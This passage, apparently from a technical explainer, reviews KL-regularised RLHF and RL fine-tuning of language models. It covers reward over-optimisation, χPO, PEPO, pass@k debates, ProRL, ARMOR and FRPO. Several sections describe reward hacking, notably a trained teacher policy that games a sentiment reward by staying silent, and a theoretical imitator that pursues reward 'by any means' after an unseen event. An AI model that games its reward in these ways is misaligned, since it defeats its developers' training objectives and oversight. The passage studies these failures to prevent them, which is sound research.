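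Real errors are unlikely to be independent of the true reward, and even seemingly mild dependence can break the result. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The reward model is right on average at every level of true reward, and all the tails are light. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors. As the score threshold rises, the average true reward of responses above it goes to 1, because within the middle range a better response needs a smaller error to pass. Kwa and colleagues state that this average goes to 0, but their point survives because it still doesn't grow without limit. With the usual KL penalty at $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy's average true reward is about 0.49, compared with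 2 if the errors were independent.

The paper tests which case applies in practice using two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. In a search for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores, the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats but gain very little reward. The paper reports a gain of 0.0257, although its own numbers give $0.01\times(2.2377-0.3329)\approx0.019$.

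These measurements are reassuring about extreme scores in those two models, but 16,000 samples are too few to measure the score of a one-in-a-million response, and a KL divergence of 13.8 nats is enough for the policy to produce such a response every time. A light-tailed score is also only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error, and even a light-tailed error doesn't rule out over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the true reward fell in the experiments with a gold model because the errors depended on the true reward, with high errors tending to fall on bad responses. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not.

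### When the reference model is an imitation

The reference model only approximates the people whose text it learned from. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can therefore be close to the reference model without being close to those people. Suppose people never do something, but the reference model and the policy each do it 1% of the time. The KL from the policy to the reference model can then be zero, while the KL from the policy to the people is infinite.

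They show that this gap becomes serious in new situations, even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator uses Bayesian reasoning to weigh every computer program that could have produced the human behavior seen so far. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\text{length}}$, with length measured in bits, so simpler programs count for more. Any program that predicts people well can be modified to behave identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on to pursue a high reward by any means. Both programs fit the data equally well because the event hasn't occurred yet. If the modification takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the modified program therefore keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.

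Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore assigns the new behavior a total probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that adopts this behavior has a KL from the imitator of at most $\Delta\log2\approx0.69\Delta$ nats, however long it continues. With $\Delta=20$, this limit is 13.9 nats.

More training data barely helps. The bound depends on the amount of data only through the event, which must be absent from the data. As the data grow, the simplest such event becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

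The theorem does not specify $\Delta$, which includes the length of the code for searching through policies. If that code took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, which would give little cause for concern about a run kept within 20 nats. The argument also requires that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are dangerous, and that a trained network resembles the ideal imitator. The theorem helps explain how a good imitator can allow behavior that people would never show, but it is less useful as an estimate for current models.

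Cohen and colleagues tested part of this account by using reinforcement learning to train a policy to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model, wrote the student's lines and was also the reference model. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a small sentiment classifier. A fixed KL penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter once the policy found a good strategy or so strong that the policy never improved. They therefore built the policy so that its KL from Mixtral could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

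With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and silence leaves room for many more replies. The policy used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher was also silent much of the time, though less reliably.

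GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's transcripts better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%. When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, the share of silent turns stayed about the same or rose, even though the KL per token was lower.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a certainty of behavior that the reference model shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the policy was further from people than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The crude reward would also have caused trouble with a perfect imitator if the budget had been large enough. (They report three runs at 20 nats and three at 10, leaving out a fourth at 10 that had learned to earn much less reward.)

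The proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps every model of human behavior that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. Suppose one model predicts that a person would answer a question 90% of the time and refuse 10%, while another predicts 70% and 30%. The imitator then answers 70% of the time, refuses 10%, and asks a person for help the remaining 20%.

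If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. The KL to the imitator is then at least as large as the KL to the people, so limiting the KL to the imitator also limits the KL to the people. In theory, the requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for language models, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a small collection of networks as a substitute when a mistake could be catastrophic.

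### Why the average ratio matters more than its logarithm

Training a reward model on the reference model's responses makes its errors small on average over those responses. That average can hide a large error on a rare response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this reason, and that the penalty should depend on the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why:

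$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\big|\le\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second square root is the typical size of the error on the reference model's responses, and more labels can reduce this error. The first is the factor by which the policy can magnify the error. Up to a constant, $C^\pi$ is the chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence between the policy and the reference model. The table compares $C^\pi$ with the KL for a policy that raises a rare behavior to 1% and changes nothing else.

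| Reference probability | KL (nats) | $C^\pi$ | Possible magnification of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 101 | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 100,001 | 316 |

Between the last two rows, $C^\pi$ grows a thousandfold while the KL less than doubles. A training set of 100,000 responses probably contains no examples of either behavior, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations.

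### Changing one line of the DPO loss

Huang and colleagues penalise the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The optimal policy for this penalty satisfies $r=\beta\,\phi(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\phi(z)=z+\log z$. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the loss of $\chi^2$-Preference Optimization (χPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\Big)-\beta\,\phi\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\right)\right]$$

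The only other change is a cap on the size of the difference inside $\sigma$. If $\beta=0.1$, the target gap is 1 and the loser's probability stays the same, DPO has to make the winner $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as likely as before, whereas with $\phi$ a factor of 8.8 is enough. More generally, if rewards span a range $R$, a response can become at most about $1+R/\beta$ times as likely, compared with the earlier limit of $\exp(R/\beta)$.

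Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a one-in-a-million type of response a score 5 points above all others. At $\beta=0.3$, the optimal policy with the KL penalty produces it about 95% of the time. With the combined penalty, its probability is only 15 in a million. But the combined penalty would limit the response just as much if its score were correct, so the extra safety can mean giving up a large improvement.

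The guarantee for χPO compares its policy with any other policy $\pi'$. With $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V$ bounds the gaps in implicit reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. What matters is that the bound contains $C^{\pi'}$ for the comparison policy alone. Guarantees for DPO instead need the data to cover every policy in the class. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a loss for imitating good responses to DPO doesn't give the same protection in general.

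The factor $e^{2R}$ makes the bound useless for predicting how many labels a real run needs. At $R=5$ the factor is about 22,000, and the number of labels grows with the square of the factor. Choosing the best $\beta$ requires knowing $C^{\pi'}$, and the bound is weaker otherwise. The condition on $V$ also has to hold for every possible response, but the loss involves only the recorded ones. If both responses in a pair become unlikely, $\phi$ is almost the same as the logarithm, so the loss alone limits the probability of responses outside the dataset no better than DPO's loss does.

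### Pessimism without knowing the source of the data

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. This is false for UltraFeedback, whose responses came from many models, including GPT-4. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption with Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO).

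PEPO splits the preference pairs into $L$ parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To save memory, each policy consists of small adjustments to a shared model. When answering a prompt, PEPO corrects for each policy's scale, gives each response the lowest probability any policy assigns it, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A response that one policy overrates by accident stays unlikely unless the others overrate it too. Cohen and colleagues' imitator similarly takes a minimum, but over models of human behavior instead of policies trained on preferences.

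To sample exactly from this combination, one draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the other policies. This is slow when the policies differ. For the main experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time.

The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates against the starting model for Llama and Mistral models trained on UltraFeedback. Each method is shown at its best epoch.

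| | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. The win rates come from each method's best epoch, so they compare peak performance and leave out any later decline. The curves over time are more relevant to resistance to over-optimisation. DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off when $L$ was 2 or 3. Stopping DPO when its validation loss was lowest did not select its best checkpoint.

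The experiments go well beyond what the theory covers. PEPO's guarantee applies when the policy can set the probability of every response separately. Its bound on the squared shortfall grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of possible responses, so it is astronomically large for ordinary text. The theory also requires more policies as the number of possible responses grows, but in the experiments, increasing the number of policies $L$ eventually hurt the 7-billion-parameter models because each policy learned from fewer pairs. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights that a developer could train further, so it suits only the last stage of training. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any direct method can have such a guarantee for general policy classes when the source of the responses is unknown.

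## Can a model kept close to its reference learn new skills?

A model can learn to do reliably what its reference model almost never does, often with a modest KL divergence from it. Finding good responses is usually a greater obstacle than the KL constraint, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a good response only after the model has produced one.

People arguing about whether fine-tuning adds skills often conflate three limits: how strongly the KL penalty discourages change, which responses the reference model can produce at all, and how many attempts it takes to find a good one.

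### A one-in-a-billion solution

Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, and an automatic checker gives correct answers a reward of 1 and all others 0. By the earlier bound on rare behaviours, a policy that always solves the problem needs a KL divergence of at least $\log 10^9\approx20.7$ nats on that prompt. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used $\beta=0.001$. At that value, the KL penalty for 20.7 nats is about 0.02, which is small compared with the reward of 1, so the optimal policy solves the problem practically every time.

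At $\beta=0.1$ the KL penalty for the same change is 2.07, which exceeds the reward for a correct answer, and the optimal policy solves the problem only about twice in 100,000 attempts. The penalty equals the reward at $\beta\approx0.048$. A KL penalty can therefore block a rare skill, but not at the low values of $\beta$ common in training reasoning models.

The reference model's *support* is the set of responses to which it gives a positive probability. A language model gives every response some probability, so support is a limit only if a sampling rule discards unlikely tokens. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, nevertheless argues that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's reasoning because it never introduces tokens outside the distribution of the base model (the model from which this training starts).

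The model also has to find correct responses by sampling. GRPO compares each response with the average of its group, so if one of 16 responses is correct, training strongly reinforces it. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the prompt. If only one in a billion samples is correct, the model would have to see the prompt about 60 million times to expect one success. The survey also cites a proof that no algorithm of this family can make progress if the base model never generates a correct answer.

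Developers can make the search easier by giving partial credit, having the model imitate solutions from another source, or training it on easier problems that use the same skills. None of these requires changing the KL penalty.

### Success within k attempts

Researchers test whether training adds skills by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, a measure called *pass@k*. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A large $k$ therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

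In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions that others had trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Their mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one at $k=128$.

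A model can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's results on these problems, though the AIME sample is tiny.

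A model's success rate in one attempt and its success rate over many attempts can move in opposite directions when training helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. The average success rate in one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 51%.

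Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds the reasoning of the trained one. The training objective doesn't imply this bound, nor does it explain why the trained model solves some problems less often than the base model. With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every prompt, so it should solve every problem at least as often as the base model. The losses must come from the training process, which adjusts one set of weights for all prompts using a limited number of samples.

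They also found that distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the imitating model could solve. This fits the search explanation, because the stronger model has already found the solutions.

### Longer training with a moving reference model

Researchers at NVIDIA disagreed in a 2025 paper, *ProRL* (short for prolonged reinforcement learning). According to Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) in *The Invisible Leash?*, they argue that base models keep up with models trained by reinforcement learning only in domains where the base models were already thoroughly trained, and that reinforcement learning can add a good deal elsewhere.

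*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on the resulting model, describes the training. The team started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Code earned partial credit for each test it passed. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001. Whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving, the team could replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimiser, discarding its running averages of past gradients.

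Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on code and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the answer format, because the starting model repeatedly put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. The model often made little progress on the harder puzzle categories, as one would expect if the limit were the search for solutions, and the team suggests that it may need example solutions first.

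Resetting the reference model loosens the constraint because $k$ ideal rounds with a reset after each are equivalent to one round at $\beta/k$, as in the earlier self-training example. In an RLHF experiment, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with keeping the original reference model while lowering $\beta$ to $\beta/k$ in round $k$. Both methods have the same ideal solution, but resets worked better. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the good region it has just found.

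It is less clear why resets helped NVIDIA's model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, attributes the benefit to the model's growing distance from a fixed reference, which increases the penalty until it outweighs the reward. The survey's own formula makes this doubtful at such a small $\beta$. The penalty adds $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$ to the weight that each sampled token gets from the reward. At $\beta=0.0001$, this equals a typical reward weight of 1 only if the policy makes the token about 10,000 times less likely than the reference model does. Small penalties can still add up if they keep pushing in the same direction, and a penalty of this size did slow the loss of variety in one of NVIDIA's tests. But each reset also restarted the optimiser, and the team sometimes changed the data or other settings at the same time, so the new reference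 model may not account for most of the benefit.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared the NVIDIA model and several others with the models they were trained from. They sampled up to 16,384 responses per problem from each model and counted the problems that only one model in each pair solved.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
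| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Even two identical models would show some gains and losses, since a rare success may turn up in one set of samples and not in the other, but gains and losses would be about equally common. Chance would almost never produce a split as uneven as 48 gains to 175 losses, but it could easily produce 16 to 23. So the evidence for a net loss is strong for the small model and weak for the last one in the table.

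The results vary by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both the starting model and the trained one solved every instance. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised single-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the trained one 30%. On three other tasks, including graph colouring with 20 points, the trained model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL's claim therefore holds for only a small share of the tasks.

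Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset in two ways: by imitating example solutions, and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts, imitation matched or beat the starting model on all six tests, while DAPO fell below it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%). Both methods used the same starting model and problems, so those don't explain why DAPO did worse with 256 attempts.

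These counts can't detect changes among very rare solutions. A model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still succeed about once in 2,700 attempts. Training could make a solution a thousand times more likely, from one in a billion to one in a million, and the problem would still count as unsolved by both models.

### Does a chain of known steps count as a new skill?

Training on short problems can help a model solve longer ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, invented four algebraic systems that no model could have seen. They used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. If the steps succeed independently, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, it solves 17% of them. In the tests, success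 on long problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse even as the average improved.

The same arithmetic applies to the one-in-a-billion solution. Suppose it has 20 steps, each of which the model gets right 35.5% of the time. Finding the whole solution by sampling takes about a billion attempts, but finding one correct step takes about three. If practice on separate steps raises each to 90%, the model solves the full problem 12% of the time, and the KL divergence for all 20 steps is about 13 nats. Such practice is possible only if something rewards the steps separately or the training data contain short problems that use them.

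Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability because the model could not solve the long problems before, by which they mean that it had no success in 128 attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate would usually fail all 128, but it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, and Yue and colleagues would then count the problem as already solvable. Much of the dispute is about how many failed attempts should count as showing that a model cannot solve a problem.

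Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes the model's outputs without reshaping how it internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was near zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and describes them as built from scratch. But a feature with a near-zero link to reasoning early in training may still have existed in some other role.

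Other work from 2026 examines when reinforcement learning succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already covers good responses well. The survey of reward modelling also links the outcome to how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. Training mostly makes success more reliable on tasks the model already solves, but it may produce new skills on tasks near that limit.

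### Training without the penalty

DAPO drops the KL term, and *Scaling Up RL* lists DeepCoder, VAPO and Skywork's reasoning models among other projects that argued for removing it. Their reason is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The penalty was also partly meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, and training with an answer checker involves no such model.

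The NVIDIA team thinks this argument applies mainly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Their own starting model could already reason coherently, so staying near it had some value. They found that a small KL penalty kept the model's outputs more varied, and GRPO needs variety because it learns by comparing responses within a group. Instead of a penalty, DAPO preserved variety by letting one update raise an unlikely token's probability further than usual, and the NVIDIA recipe uses both methods.

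In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with PPO on chat prompts and on programming problems. Without a constraint, the reward increased at first, then collapsed as the KL rose sharply. With an ordinary KL penalty, training was stable, but both the reward and the KL soon levelled off.

They propose a constraint that acts only when a response needs correcting. The original model copies each response from the policy, changing only what needs to be corrected. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, training pushes the policy towards it. When a response is good, the original model copies it unchanged and the constraint has almost no effect, however far the policy has moved. In the same experiments, the reward kept rising along with the KL.

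Ma and colleagues then added this constraint to DAPO and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Its average score on four programming tests was 30.8% higher, in relative terms, than with DAPO alone. They present this as an advantage over a fixed constraint, but DAPO normally has no KL penalty, so the comparison may show only that having some constraint helps. The corrections also give the policy extra examples to imitate.

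### When a penalty only delays the decline

Even a perfect checker doesn't prevent a model from learning habits that work only on the training problems. In *ARMOR*, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked. After that, the training reward kept rising while AIME accuracy fell. They returned to the best checkpoint, made it the reference model and continued training with KL penalties of different strengths. With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell, but later. At $\beta=1$, it held steady but did not improve. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, accuracy fell quickly.

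They explain the failure by the direction of the KL divergence, which lets the policy drop the reference model's good methods with little penalty. Their measurements fit this explanation. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the penalised divergence, but the divergence in the opposite direction, which is sensitive to dropped methods, fell much more slowly.

ARMOR replaces the penalty with examples. Each group of responses includes one correct answer from the reference model, so the policy keeps training on methods that it might otherwise lose. ARMOR also changes DAPO's limit on each update, which stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set fraction. ARMOR applies this limit to the token's probability under a mixture of the policy and the reference model, so the policy can recover a neglected method faster. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01 under the policy and 0.5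 under the reference model. With a limit of 20%, a DAPO update can raise the policy's probability to 0.012. With a mixture of 90% policy and 10% reference model, an ARMOR update can raise it to 0.023.

Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 40.6% at DAPO's best checkpoint to 45.8% after 200 more steps. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 45.6% to 54.3%. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose by less than 2 points for both models, so most of the gain came from more reliably solving problems they could already solve. Using only the reference answers stabilised training but left accuracy lower, while using only the mixture raised peak accuracy but did not prevent the later decline. Resetting the reference model periodically also worked better than keeping it fixed.

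### What staying close preserves

Keeping the KL small can protect abilities that the new training doesn't reward. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral and four sizes of Qwen2.5 to handle harmful requests safely, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics under many settings. The further a model moved, the more its safety and helpfulness scores fell. Helpfulness nearly collapsed around 0.3 nats per token, and larger models lost less at the same distance.

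By this standard, learning one rare solution moves the model only slightly from its reference. Over a 1,000-token answer, 20.7 nats come to about 0.02 nats per token, the lower end of the range that Sabbaghi and colleagues observed in ordinary fine-tuning. But their evidence only shows that KL and forgetting are correlated. Higher learning rates and longer training increase both, so a KL penalty might not have preserved the lost abilities.

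A small KL is no guarantee either, since a few nats are enough to make an occasional harmful answer routine. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore try to make the first round of training more robust. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), maximises the reward of the worst policy within a given KL distance of the current one. That worst policy multiplies the probability of each response by $\exp(-r/\lambda)$ and rescales, which leads to the objective

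$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\exp(-r(x,y)/\lambda)\big]$$

together with the usual KL penalty. A small $\lambda$ gives great weight to bad responses. At $\lambda=0.2$, a model that earns a reward of 1 in 95% of cases and 0 in the rest has a value of only 0.58, while one that always earns 0.9 has a value of 0.9.

They also tested whether a skill survives training on a different one. GRPO and FRPO with $\lambda=2$ both raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 56.6% to 73.0%. They then fine-tuned both models on 25,000 programming examples. Both models improved to about 62% on the MBPP+ programming test, but mathematics accuracy fell to 64.5% for the FRPO model and to 42.3% for the GRPO model, which was lower than before its mathematics training. Across seven values of $\lambda$, FRPO's mathematics accuracy after the programming training ranged from 44.5% to 64.5%. All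 seven did better than GRPO, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on $\lambda$.
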